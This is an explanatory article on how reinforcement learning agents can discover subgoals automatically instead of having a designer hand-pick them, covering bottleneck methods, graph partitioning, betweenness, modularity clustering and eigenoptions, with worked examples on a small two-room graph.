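# Automatic subgoal discovery as a substitute for hand-chosen subgoals

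## Hand-chosen subgoals and what would have to replace them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in some state and takes an action. It then finds itself in a new state and receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

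$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In a maze, for instance, the state is the agent's position, the actions are steps in four directions, and the reward might be 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else.

That maze has a sparse reward, one that is zero almost everywhere and typically comes only when the agent finishes the task. Designers often cope by dividing the task into subgoals, which are intermediate states or conditions that the agent earns a reward for reaching. A person usually picks the subgoals, but since about 2001 researchers have built methods that find them automatically. It is not obvious whether these methods do without the designer's knowledge or just rely on it in another part of their design.

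### Why a sparse reward defeats random exploration

The textbook example is the "combination lock" in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a chain of H states with a reward only at the far end. In each state, one action moves the agent along the chain and the other ends the episode (one attempt at the task). An agent that has never reached the reward has no feedback to learn from, so it acts at random and reaches the end with probability $2^{-H}$. For a chain of 20 steps, that is about one attempt in a million.

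A common exploration method called ε-greedy usually takes the action that currently looks best, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. It does no better on the lock, because before the first reward no action looks better than another. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) estimates that with A actions to choose from, finding a sparse reward H steps away takes around $A^H$ samples.

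Strictly speaking, undirected exploration causes the difficulty, not sparse reward by itself. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) compares two agents on a similar problem of size N. An agent that explores by randomly perturbing its actions needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to learn the best policy. The other agent learns it within N episodes because it is optimistic about what it has not yet tried and will take many steps in a row to find out. Subgoals instead bring the rewards closer together, so that exploration can stay undirected.

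Closer rewards can also lead the agent away from the goal. The ε-greedy paper includes a task with "breadcrumbs", small rewards that the agent collects the first time it touches each one. ε-greedy does well when the trail leads to the goal, but when it leads into a corner, the agent follows it and gets stuck. Finding the goal once again takes exponentially many episodes, so a bad subgoal can leave the agent no better off than having none.

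### From subgoal to option

As an example, suppose an agent moves between two rooms joined by a door. Room A has three states, a1, a2 and a3, each one step from the other two. Room B has b1, b2 and b3, arranged the same way. The door state d is one step from a3 and b3 and has no other neighbours. The agent can also stay put in any state.

```
a1              b1
 | \           / |
 |  a3 -- d -- b3 |
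 | /           \ |
a2              b2
```

A state graph has a node for each state and an edge between any two states one action apart. The one pictured here is the two-room graph.

The agent now starts at a1, the only reward is at b1, and each episode ends after four steps, the length of the shortest route. The agent has three choices at a1, four at a3, three at d and four at b3, so random choice finds the reward once in 144 episodes on average. If there is also a reward at the door, the agent can learn the route in two halves. Random choice produces the two steps to d once in 12 episodes and, after the agent has learned them, the two steps from d to b1 also once in 12. The total is 24 episodes instead of 144, on the generous assumption that one success is enough to learn each half. The difference becomes much larger on longer routes, because the numbers of episodes for each part are added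 instead of multiplied.

Researchers use options to let an agent choose "go to the door" as easily as a single step. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩, where I is the set of states in which the option may start, π is the policy it follows, and β(s) is the probability that it stops on reaching state s. A primitive action is an option that always lasts one step.

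A subgoal determines every part of the triple except the policy. For the door, the starting set is {a1, a2, a3}, and the stopping rule is β = 1 at d and 0 inside room A. The agent receives a reward of 1 for arriving at d and 0 otherwise. This reward is intrinsic, meaning that the learning method computes it instead of getting it from the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find the policy, which is to go from a1 or a2 to a3, and from a3 to d.

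Sutton and colleagues tried this on a larger grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with eight hand-built options that each led from a room to one of its two hallways. They put the goal in a hallway and ran a planner that updates its estimate of every state's value in repeated sweeps. With hallway options, the planner had a complete and optimal policy after two sweeps. With primitive actions alone, two sweeps carried useful values only two cells from the goal. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could no longer solve the task because they only stop at hallways, so the planner needed the primitive actions again. They also showed that an agent wandering at random can learn the hallway options if reaching the target hallway is worth 1 and reaching any other exit is worth 0. They explicitly left open the question of where the subgoals themselves come from.

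A reward given only for reaching a subgoal also ignores the task's rewards and penalties along the way. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses this by having the option collect the task's own reward. When the option stops, it also receives the estimated value of the state it stops in, plus a bonus if a particular feature is high there. In the paper's illustrative example, that feature still marks a hallway, a familiar hand-chosen subgoal.

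### What a person supplied in Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test for sparse rewards. In the first room, the player has to climb down ladders, cross the floor to a key (100 points) and carry it to a door (300 points). The player earns no points before reaching the key. DQN, the deep reinforcement learning system that had done well on many other Atari games, scored 0, and the best comparable system averaged 4.16.

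Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reached about 400 points per episode with a two-level agent called h-DQN. The upper level picks an object on the screen as the current subgoal, and the lower level learns to get there. The human contribution is easy to list:

- A custom object detector proposed the candidates. Their results track six: the key, two doors and three ladders.
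- The researchers fixed the relation that counts as success, namely that the player's figure *reaches* the object. A hand-written critic checked this from relative positions and paid 1 or 0.
- They added a mask to the lower level's input that marks where the chosen object is.
- They set a training schedule in which the lower level first practised on randomly chosen objects for about 2.3 million steps, before both levels trained together for another 2 million.

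The agent still had to learn how to move and, as Kulkarni and colleagues point out, which candidates were worth pursuing. That is a real achievement, but the list of candidates made the problem much easier. Ladders score no points but matter because they lead to the key. A list that includes them reduces the search from sequences of joystick moves to sequences of a few objects. The researchers named automatic discovery of objects among the pieces missing for the rest of the game.

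In *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018) supplied more designer knowledge, meaning anything a person provides about which states, distinctions or behaviours matter for the tasks at hand. Their expert gave four subgoals in order (bottom of the right stair, key, back to the stair, door), with tests for when each one succeeds or ends. Even the best execution of this sequence takes more than 200 primitive actions. Designer knowledge also includes their limit of one life per episode, which they imposed because an agent with spare lives can grab the key, die, and restart near the beginning without walking back.

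For comparison, they ran h-DQN with the same success tests but without the expert's ordering. It learned far more slowly, and even with only the first two subgoals it mostly failed to learn the second. This fits poorly with the original 400 points, though the single-life rule makes the two set-ups hard to compare. It seems clear that knowing the right places is only part of what the expert contributed. Even so, the expert only has to write down the sequence and some simple detectors once, and does not need to be able to play the game.

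### The discovery loop and its entry points

Automatic discovery has to replace that expert. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, give a template that fits nearly all the methods:

1. Collect experience by acting in the environment.
2. Specify subgoals, or some other objective for each option, from that experience.
3. Learn options that achieve them.
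4. Learn a higher-level policy that chooses among the options, then go back to step 1.

With hand-chosen subgoals, a person does step 2 and the machine does the rest. The main families of discovery methods differ mostly in how they automate that step. Bottleneck methods look for states like d that many paths must pass through, eigenoptions follow the overall shape of the state graph, and DIAYN trains skills (policies selected by a label) so that a second network can tell them apart. Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding the structure can take more samples and computation than solving the task directly, so discovery is worthwhile mainly when many tasks reuse the result.

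A person can still get into this loop in at least five places.

- State features, the quantities that describe a state to the method. If the features of the two-room graph recorded only "room A" or "room B" and counted the door as part of A, no method could find the door. The effect can be large in practice. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes an exploration algorithm that keeps an archive of distinct situations, and in Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 666,474 points with domain knowledge in its description of a situation, far more than without. According to *First return, then explore* (2020), that knowledge consisted of the current room, the x-y position, the keys in hand and the level.

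- Exploration data. Under the four-step random episodes above, only one episode in 16 enters room B at all. After ten episodes it is slightly more likely than not that the agent has never been there, and in its data the door is then a dead end. *Learning and Exploiting Multiple Subgoals for Fast Exploration in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) raises this as an objection to bottleneck methods in general: they need a lot of statistics about the environment, which are hardest to get exactly where rewards are sparse. Somebody who arranges better data, by choosing start states for example, is helping.

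- The objective. A method has to rank candidates by something. Starting from a1, a score for the number of routes through a state favours d, while a score for distance travelled favours b1 and b2.

- Settings, such as the number of options, how long each may run, and the discount factor. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that on a chain of just nine states learning went best with a discount between 0.5 and 0.9 and got worse on either side. They also note that the cost of finding good settings is often hidden, because researchers take over values that someone else tuned on the same problems.

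- Selection of results. An agent in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) discovered subgoals in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, and the researchers then kept the ones that did not overlap, 11 in all. This is a mild filter. A person who looks through a hundred skills and keeps the four that walk forward is doing something much closer to choosing subgoals by hand.

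It would be too easy to conclude from this list that every method is hand-designed in disguise. Any learning algorithm embodies some assumption, and what matters is how often a person has to supply a new one. "The key opens the door" is knowledge of one task and worthless in the next game. "States that join two regions make good subgoals" is also a designer's belief, but someone can write it down once and run it in a thousand environments. Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and Kaplanis (2017), in *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, drew this line when they replaced subgoals "handcrafted for specific tasks" with a generic class of subgoals for visual environments. (The subgoals turned out to help for an unexpected reason. An agent that was paid the same intrinsic reward on top of the game's own did about as well in Montezuma's Revenge, so the gain came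 more from learning useful features than from reusing options.)

The practical test is to apply a method to new environments without changing it. Hessel and colleagues ran this test on parts of a learning system other than subgoals. They replaced several Atari-specific heuristics with adaptive components, and performance across 57 Atari games stayed competitive. They then applied both versions, without further tuning, to 28 continuous control tasks, where the adaptive version did much better. A subgoal discovery method that passed such a test would have a strong claim to have replaced the designer, even though a person invented its rule for finding subgoals.

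One view is that the environment's own structure can replace the designer's choices. Doorways and distant regions exist whether or not anyone points them out, and an agent that finds them through its own experience can keep acquiring options long after a person would have stopped writing them. Another view is that structure alone cannot determine which parts of an environment matter, so every method relies on someone's judgement. On this view, it is better to state that judgement openly, since even a little can help a lot, as with the four subgoals of Le and colleagues. The first view is weaker if its methods work only with features or settings that a person picked for the task at hand. The second is much weaker if one fixed rule, with nobody adjusting it, keeps finding useful subgoals in environments its inventors never saw.

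## Subgoals from bottlenecks in the state graph

Every route from room A to room B in the two-room graph goes through the door, d. This is true whether the reward is at b1, at b2 or nowhere, because it depends only on how the states connect. If bottlenecks like the door make good subgoals, an agent can find them in its own record of which states follow which, without using the reward and perhaps without a designer's help.

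Şimşek and Barto (2004), in *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these states, which they call access states, make good subgoals. Reaching one lets the agent explore a region it would rarely enter by chance. Knowing how to reach one also stays useful when the task changes, since getting to the door helps whatever the agent has to do in the next room. In the two-room graph, suppose the agent starts at a1 and faces ten tasks in turn, each with the reward at b1 or b2. Random choice needs 144 episodes per task on average, or 1,440 in all. If the agent instead takes 12 episodes to learn to reach d, then 12 more per task to search onward from there, the total falls to 132.

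Floor plans are the simplest case, but elevators and airports are also access states, as is the end of one stage of a job if the next stage cannot begin without it. Klissarov and colleagues add that options leading to a bottleneck speed up learning, because the agent's value estimates propagate many steps at a time, and only along paths that pass through the bottleneck. Solway and colleagues gave formal support for using bottlenecks as subgoals in 2014. However, options that lead only to doorways can also slow exploration.

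A program needs an exact definition of a bottleneck, and researchers have proposed several. These definitions identify slightly different states, and each requires something different from the user.

### Comparing successes with failures

McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, started from the agent's attempts at a task. Diverse density is high for states that successful attempts share and failed attempts lack. The method has four steps:

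1. Sort the recorded trajectories (sequences of visited states) into a set T⁺ that reached the goal and a set T⁻ that did not.
2. For each state s and trajectory τ, compute P(s ∈ τ), the number of visits to s divided by the length of τ.
3. Combine these fractions into one score per state.
4. Create an option for reaching each state whose score exceeds a threshold.

The score is

$$DD(s) = \prod_{\tau \in T^+} P(s \in \tau) \prod_{\tau \in T^-} \bigl(1 - P(s \in \tau)\bigr)$$

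In the two-room graph with the reward at b1, the only successful four-step trajectory is a1, a3, d, b3, b1, and each of its states gets a score of 0.20. Adding one failed trajectory, a1, a2, a3, a1, a2, lowers the score of a1 to 0.12 and that of a3 to 0.16, while d, b3 and b1 stay at 0.20. Further failures could give d and b3 different scores, but none can lower the score of b1, because any attempt that visits b1 is a success. The goal therefore always scores at least as high as the door, and someone has to add a rule that excludes it.

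A more serious problem is that diverse density depends on the reward. The agent must succeed before the method can start, and success is rare when reward is sparse. Şimşek and Barto raise this objection in *Skill characterization based on betweenness* (2008) and add that the method misses every bottleneck off the route to the goal. As a remedy, Stolle and Precup (2002) proposed looking for states that recur in the solutions to many tasks with different starts and goals. This finds more general subgoals, but a person must supply the family of tasks and the agent must first solve them.

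### Cutting the graph in two

Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, in *Q-Cut* (2002), turned to the graph itself and treated it as a network of pipes. The narrowest place between two points limits how much can flow from one to the other, and standard max-flow/min-cut algorithms find that place. Q-Cut runs alongside ordinary learning:

1. Make each visited state a node and each observed transition i → j an arc.
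2. Give the arc a capacity of n(i→j)/n(i), the share of visits to i that the agent followed with a move to j.
3. Choose a source s and a target t, and find the set of arcs with the smallest total capacity whose removal separates them. This splits the states into $N_s$ and $N_t$.
4. Keep the cut only if its quality exceeds a threshold. The quality is

$$Q = \frac{|N_s|\,|N_t|}{A(N_s, N_t)}$$

where $A$ is the number of arcs joining the two parts. A high value means that few arcs separate two large regions.

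5. For each cut arc, take the state at its far end, in $N_t$, as a subgoal. The agent learns the option by replaying its recorded experience with an artificial reward at that state.

If every edge in the two-room graph has capacity 1, the minimum cut between a1 and b1 also has capacity 1, and two cuts achieve it. Removing a3–d makes d the subgoal, while removing d–b3 makes b3 the subgoal. Both cuts have a quality of 3 × 4 / 1 = 12, so a tie-breaking rule in the code determines the subgoal.

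Q-Cut's own capacities break the tie. An agent that acts at random leaves a3 for d a quarter of the time and leaves d for b3 a third of the time, so the cut at a3 → d has the lower capacity and Q-Cut picks the door. But this result depends on the agent's behavior. Once the agent has learned to walk straight from a3 to d, that arc has a capacity near 1 and the cut moves to the other side of the door. Menache and colleagues also considered raw counts and a constant capacity, and chose relative frequency because it identified bottlenecks best in their experiments. That choice took a little designer knowledge, since someone had to know which states were the correct bottlenecks.

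The first Q-Cut experiment used two grid mazes, each with two rooms. One maze had a single passage between the rooms, and the other had two. The agent started at a random place in the left room, received a reward of 1 at a goal in the right room, and moved in the intended direction 90% of the time. Q-Cut looked for a new cut every 1,000 steps. Averaged over 50 runs, it noticeably outperformed plain Q-learning (a standard method that learns a value for each action in each state) within two or three episodes. Diverse density had needed about 25 episodes in the same single-passage maze.

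These numbers are impressive, but the researchers chose the goal as the target t and a random state in the left room as the source s, which nearly guarantees a cut at the passage. They call the choice of s and t "task dependent" and suggest using states far apart in time or space when no goal is available.

A single global cut also works less well as the graph grows, so an extended version of the method splits the graph at each bottleneck and then searches the pieces separately. In a six-room maze, this version found its first bottleneck halfway through the first episode on average and two more during the second. The agent had little or no experience of the goal by then, which supports the claim that an agent can find bottlenecks before it finds rewards.

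### Judging by recent experience

A global cut can miss a useful state or select it along with many others. Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005), in *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, give the example of an open grid with one shortcut between two distant cells. The ends of the shortcut are worth reaching, but the best cut of the whole grid also crosses many ordinary edges, so it yields 20 other states as subgoals. Similarly, the front door of a house matters to someone inside, but no sensible division of a city map runs through it.

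Relative novelty, the method of Şimşek and Barto, needs no graph at all. It relies on the fact that an agent passing through a door goes from states it has seen a lot recently to states it has not. They define the novelty of a set of states as $1/\sqrt{\bar n}$, where $\bar n$ is the average number of recent visits to each. The relative novelty of a state is the novelty of the states that follow it, including itself, divided by the novelty of those that precede it:

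$$RN = \sqrt{\bar n_{\text{before}} / \bar n_{\text{after}}}$$

If the agent has visited a1, a2 and a3 nine times each when it first steps to d, b3 and b1, the door's score is √(9/1) = 3. The counts reset to zero periodically, usually at the start of an episode, because only recent novelty matters.

One high score is weak evidence, so the method collects scores over many visits. It therefore needs an estimate of how often a real doorway scores high. Şimşek and Barto estimated this from a thousand random walks in a two-room gridworld, scoring each visit using the seven steps before it and the seven after. The doorway scored above 2 on 7.1% of its visits, while other states did so on 0.56% of theirs. They also assumed that ordinary states are 100 times as common as doorways and that a false subgoal does 100 times as much harm as a missed one, since an agent wastes a lot of effort on a bad subgoal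 before learning that it is worthless. With these numbers, a state with 100 scores becomes a subgoal if at least seven of them exceed 2.

The calibration requires an environment where a person already knows the right subgoals. The method found the doorway in 25 of 30 runs in that gridworld, but this is weak evidence because the settings were calibrated there. The results from other environments, where the researchers kept the same settings, are more interesting. In the six-room maze, the method proposed an average of 15.3 subgoals per run. Only 30% were doorways and another 24% were one step away from a doorway, yet the agent still learned much faster than without them.

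They also tested relative novelty on Taxi, a standard problem in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid must pick up a passenger at one of four marked squares and deliver them to another. The method found an average of 25.8 subgoals per run, and 78% of these were reaching the passenger or picking them up, although nothing in the method is specific to passengers. It therefore passes a modest version of the practical test, which is whether a method works unchanged in a new environment.

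L-Cut, from Şimşek and colleagues, combines the local view with a graph:

1. Build a small graph from the last stretch of experience (500 transitions at most in their tests), weighting each edge by how often the agent used it.
2. Divide the states into blocks A and B so as to minimise

$$NCut(A,B) = \frac{cut(A,B)}{vol(A)} + \frac{cut(B,A)}{vol(B)}$$

Here cut(A,B) is the number of transitions from A to B, and vol(A) is the number of all transitions that start in A. The first fraction estimates the chance of leaving A in one step, and the second does the same for B.

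3. If NCut is below a threshold, count the states at either end of the crossing edges as "hits".
4. Make a state a subgoal after enough observations if it was a hit in a large enough share of them.

L-Cut doesn't require anyone to choose a source or a target. The tie on the two-room graph also matters less, because d is an endpoint of the crossing edge in both possible cuts, while a3 and b3 are each an endpoint in only one. But with random actions, NCut on that graph is 1/10 + 1/13, or about 0.18, which is above the published threshold of 0.05, so L-Cut would reject the door. A cut with one crossing edge passes only if each side has more than about 40 possible moves. An option for leaving a three-state room may be unnecessary, but the threshold still determines how big a region has to be, and the researchers set it by intuition.

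Experiments with L-Cut supported the intuition fairly well. In 50 trials on a two-room gridworld, L-Cut found exactly one subgoal each time, the doorway in 34 trials and a state next to it in the other 16. In Taxi, with the same settings, it found an average of 12.2 subgoals per trial, and 93% of them concerned reaching or picking up the passenger. When the researchers varied both main thresholds in Taxi, no combination did worse than plain Q-learning. In the gridworld, an agent with about as many options leading to randomly chosen states learned poorly, so the choice of subgoal mattered and not just the presence of options. L-Cut also needed a tiny penalty for each step to perform well in the gridworld, because without it the agent had no reason to prefer a single step to a long option.

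### Counting shortest paths

Şimşek and Barto argued in 2008 that partitioning only gets at what makes a doorway useful indirectly. A doorway is useful because it lies *between* many pairs of places that the agent might want to travel between. Network researchers already had a measure for this, betweenness:

$$b(v) = \sum_{s \neq t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\, w_{st}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes from s to t, $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through v, and $w_{st}$ is the weight given to the journey from s to t, equal to 1 if all journeys matter equally. The subgoals are the local maxima, the states that score higher than their immediate neighbours.

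Counting each pair of states once, the door d scores 9 in the two-room graph, because it lies between the two states of every pair with one state in each room. State a3 scores 8, because it lies between either of a1 and a2 and any of d, b1, b2 and b3. By symmetry b3 also scores 8, and the remaining states score 0. The door is the only local maximum, and finding it did not require anyone to supply a threshold, a source or a successful attempt.

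The door's lead is small. With n states in each room, the door scores n², and the state next to it scores n² − 1 plus the number of paths within its own room that pass through it. In the two-room graph there are no such paths, since a1 and a2 are neighbours. Without the edge between them, a3 would rise to 9 and tie with d. In a larger grid room, many such paths pass through the state beside the door, so it outscores the door. Şimşek and Barto saw this in their gridworld, where the local maxima were the two states on either side of the doorway. An agent loses almost nothing by stopping one step early, but the definition selects a slightly different state from the one people have in mind.

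Their main experiment tested whether subgoals discovered once help with many tasks. In each of three environments, the agent performed 100 tasks with randomly chosen goals. One version of the agent had only primitive actions, another also had options for reaching the local maxima of betweenness, and a control version had the same number of options leading to random states. The betweenness options improved performance greatly, while the random options sometimes helped, but much less. In Playroom, one of the environments, an agent with an eye, a hand and a marker operates a light switch, a music button, a bell and a toy monkey. Betweenness peaked at the states from which the agent could change the light, the music or the monkey's mood, which are about the same subgoals a person would have chosen.

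Tic-Tac-Toe required more human help. The researchers gave weight 1 to paths that end in a win and 0 to all others. With these weights, the highest-scoring position let the agent set up a fork, a double threat that the opponent cannot block. But a player cannot force one particular board position, so a separate option for each position was of little use. The researchers therefore had to recognize what the ten fork positions found by the measure had in common and merge them into a single skill. They also left out the maxima that only allowed an immediate win, and gave the skill a high starting value so that the agent would use it often.

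Another of their examples complicates the claim that bottlenecks exist whatever the reward is. In an open grid, crossing some squares carries 100 times the penalty of crossing others. Low-penalty gaps between the high-penalty squares work like doorways, though the transitions contain no doorway. Relative novelty and L-Cut found fewer than 0.05 subgoals per trial there. Betweenness found the gaps because its shortest paths take the penalties into account. So the structure that matters to an agent is sometimes in the reward, and a method that ignores the reward will miss it.

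To compute betweenness, the agent must know the whole graph, and the computing time grows with the number of states times the number of edges. Şimşek and Barto also tried a version that looks for local maxima in small graphs, each built from 1,000 steps of a random walk. It found the doorways of a six-room grid and the low-penalty gaps, but it again needed thresholds of 10 observations and a 20% share of hits.

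### Regions at several scales

Another possibility is to look for the regions first and build options that travel between them. Mannor, Menache and colleagues, in *Dynamic Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning via Clustering* (2004), did this by clustering a map that the agent draws as it learns. Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to many levels at once. They look for clusters with high modularity:

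$$\sum_i \left( e_{ii} - \rho\, a_i^2 \right)$$

For cluster i, $e_{ii}$ is the share of all edges that lie inside it and $a_i$ is the share that touch it at all. The resolution parameter ρ sets how strongly the measure penalises large clusters. A method called the Louvain algorithm then works from the bottom up:

1. Put each state in a cluster of its own.
2. Move states one at a time into neighbouring clusters as long as modularity rises.
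3. Treat each resulting cluster as a single node and repeat, until nothing improves.

Each round produces one level of the hierarchy. Each level has an option for going from each cluster to each neighbouring one, and these options call options from the level below as their steps. For example, crossing a building can consist of crossing rooms, which consists of crossing parts of rooms.

Dividing the two-room graph into two clusters, room A and room B with the door, scores 0.23 when ρ = 1, while leaving it undivided scores 0. With ρ = 0.05, the value Evans and Şimşek used, the undivided graph scores higher, at 0.95 against 0.84. A low ρ does little harm, because the algorithm keeps the smaller clusters as lower levels. In Evans and Şimşek's tests, low values consistently worked better, and only values of 10 or more made the options useless. However, they discard any level whose clusters average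 fewer than four states, and these two average 3.5, so with its published settings the method, like L-Cut, would find no subgoal in a world this small.

Evans and Şimşek's hierarchy has the best results in larger worlds of any method in this family. They compared it with five other ways of generating options, including betweenness, in six environments with 40 runs each. It learned clearly fastest in all but the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where no set of options did much better than primitive actions. Its lead was larger still in a two-floor office with 2,537 states, where some of the alternatives learned nothing. The algorithm also adapted the number of levels to the environment, reaching eight in an office with a thousand floors and about a million states, though that test measured only the depth of the hierarchy and not how well an agent learns with it.

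All these agents received options computed from the complete graph, with policies trained in advance, so the learning curves leave out the work of discovery. Evans and Şimşek also tested an agent that started with an empty graph and rebuilt its hierarchy five times in the first 5,000 steps. It learned only slightly more slowly than the agent with full information. The result is encouraging, but the test used a small set of rooms that a wandering agent soon covers.

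### Larger and continuous state spaces

A robot arm never returns to exactly the same position, so a graph with one node per state is useless to it. Klissarov and colleagues name this as the main obstacle for bottleneck methods. Evans and Şimşek tried a standard workaround on a version of Pinball, in which the agent pushes a ball around obstacles. They sampled 4,000 positions, joined each to its ten nearest neighbours, and ran the Louvain algorithm on the resulting graph. The clusters followed the gaps between the obstacles sensibly, but the researchers did not train an agent with them. The ball also came to rest after each push, so two coordinates described the whole state, and straight-line distance was a reasonable estimate of what one push could reach. A state made up of joint angles and velocities would need a better measure.

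In *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations*, Mesbah, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) find subgoals without a state graph. Their agent learns one policy for individual states and a coarser one for 3 × 3 blocks of states. The blocks work well in the middle of a room, where the same action is best in neighbouring states and they can share experience. Near a doorway, the best action differs between neighbouring states, so the coarse policy becomes uncertain and the agent switches to the detailed one. Places where it often switches become subgoals. In a two-room grid, the method had identified the doorway by episode 40. By episode 50 it had also identified states along the best route to the goal, which suggests that the task influences which subgoals it finds. The method assumes that someone has chosen a suitable block size.

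Other recent work keeps a graph but learns its nodes. *Enhancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Subgoal Graph Learning* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) links subgoals in a learned representation and directs the agent to the edge of the region it has explored. This speeds up exploration in long continuous control tasks, but the subgoals are frontiers rather than bottlenecks, and the quality of the links depends on the representation. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses no graph and instead cuts recorded trajectories into reusable pieces, even in the full version of Minecraft, but someone has to provide the trajectories.

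The number of bottleneck subgoals can also multiply with each variable in the state. Taxi's grid has two squares that act as navigational bottlenecks, but a state also includes where the passenger is (five possibilities) and where they want to go (four), so Şimşek and Barto counted those two squares as 40 separate access states. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) argue that methods whose subgoals specify the whole state generally have this problem, and give the agent more options than it can use, each of which works only in narrow circumstances. Their algorithm gives each subgoal only the few features that matter to it, so "be at this square" would be one subgoal wherever the passenger is. It explores quickly in three sparse-reward environments with images as input, including Montezuma's Revenge. The agent still needs a set of features to select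 from, and what counts as one node in the graph depends on them.

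## Eigenoptions: subgoals from the overall shape of the state graph

Bottleneck methods search for states that stand out, so they are of little use in an open field or a long corridor, where none do. *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2017) proposed a method that also works there. It finds the main directions in which the whole state graph extends, then gives the agent options, called eigenoptions, for travelling both ways along each direction. Some eigenoptions end at doorways, although the method does not search for them.

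### The graph Laplacian

Let A be the adjacency matrix of the state graph, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two states and a 0 elsewhere. Let D be a diagonal matrix that holds each state's number of neighbours. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A. If e gives a number to every state, then multiplying e by L compares each state with its neighbours:

$$(Le)(s) = \sum_{s' \text{ next to } s} \bigl(e(s) - e(s')\bigr)$$

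An eigenvector of L is a nonzero vector e for which Le = λe, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. When e has length 1, its eigenvalue equals the sum of (e(s) − e(s′))² over all edges, so a low eigenvalue means that e is smooth, changing little between neighboring states. The lowest eigenvalue is always 0, and the constant vector is an eigenvector for it. The second eigenvector is the smoothest one at right angles to the constant vector, the third is the smoothest at right angles to the first two, and so on.

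Heat flow illustrates what the low eigenvectors capture. Suppose the edges conduct heat and the states start at different temperatures. A temperature pattern proportional to e fades at rate λ. In the two-room graph, differences within a room fade quickly because its three states are all connected to each other. A difference between the rooms lasts much longer because all the heat has to pass through the door.

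The symmetry of the graph makes that slow pattern easy to calculate. Put 1 at a1 and a2, x at a3 and 0 at d, with the opposite values in room B. The eigenvector equation at a1 is λ = 1 − x, and at a3 it is λx = 3x − 2. Together they give x² + 2x − 2 = 0, so x = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73 and λ = 2 − √3 ≈ 0.268. The three smoothest eigenvectors are:

| Eigenvalue | a1 | a2 | a3 | d | b3 | b2 | b1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
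| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.268 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.73 | −1 | −1 |
| 1.59 | 1 | 1 | −0.59 | −2.83 | −0.59 | 1 | 1 |

The other eigenvalues are 3 (twice), 3.73 and 4.41.

### From an eigenvector to an option

Machado and colleagues turn an eigenvector into an intrinsic reward by paying the agent for each step uphill:

$$r(s, s') = e(s') - e(s)$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds the policy that maximizes this reward. Machado and colleagues also add a "terminate" action worth 0, which gives a stopping rule without a threshold. The option stops in any state where no action has a positive value, and it can start in every other state. The undiscounted rewards along a path add up to e at the end minus e at the start, so a path that returns to its starting state earns a total of zero. They proved that every eigenoption has at least one stopping state if the discount factor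 is below 1.

If e is an eigenvector, then so is −e, with the same eigenvalue, and which of the two a computer returns is arbitrary. The method therefore uses both. In the two-room graph, the second eigenvector gives an option that ends at a1 or a2, and its negative gives one that ends at b1 or b2. From a1, the second option goes through a3, the door d and b3, and ends deep in the other room. Its four steps give rewards of 0.27, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.27. Because the agent gets a reward at every step, the option is easier to learn than one that gives a reward only for reaching a subgoal.

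An agent choosing at random finds a reward at b1 in one episode in 144. If it can also pick these two options, and breaks the tie between b1 and b2 at random, it finds the reward in more than one episode in eight.

The third eigenvector has its extreme value at the door, so the negative of that eigenvector gives an option that goes to d from anywhere and stops. The door is a subgoal here after all, but only in the second pair of options. (The 2017 experiments used a normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1/2}(D-A)D^{-1/2}$. On this graph its second eigenvector is (1, 1, 0.93, 0, −0.93, −1, −1), which produces the same options.)

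### Few options hurt and many help

Machado and colleagues tested eigenoptions in three grids: an open 10 × 10 room, a maze shaped like the letter I, and the four-room grid. The options took the agent down corridors and to the corners of the open room. In the four-room grid, the first options moved the agent between rooms, and only the fifth ended at a doorway. The options also had different time scales. In the open room, the fourth stopped about twice as often as the second.

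To measure exploration, they introduced diffusion time, the average number of decisions that an agent acting at random needs to get from one randomly chosen state to another. They added options in order of eigenvalue and recomputed the diffusion time as they went. The first few options made exploration worse than primitive actions alone, and exploration became much better only once there were enough options. Because a long option can undo dozens of single steps, an agent with only a few long options spends its time going back and forth between their endpoints and seldom reaches the states in between.

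Doorway options have this problem too. When the researchers gave the agent four options, each leading from a room to its nearest doorway, diffusion time in the four-room grid was longer than with primitive actions alone. This is consistent with the earlier finding that hallway options speed up planning, because a planner still considers every other action, while an agent exploring at random loses time whenever it picks the wrong option.

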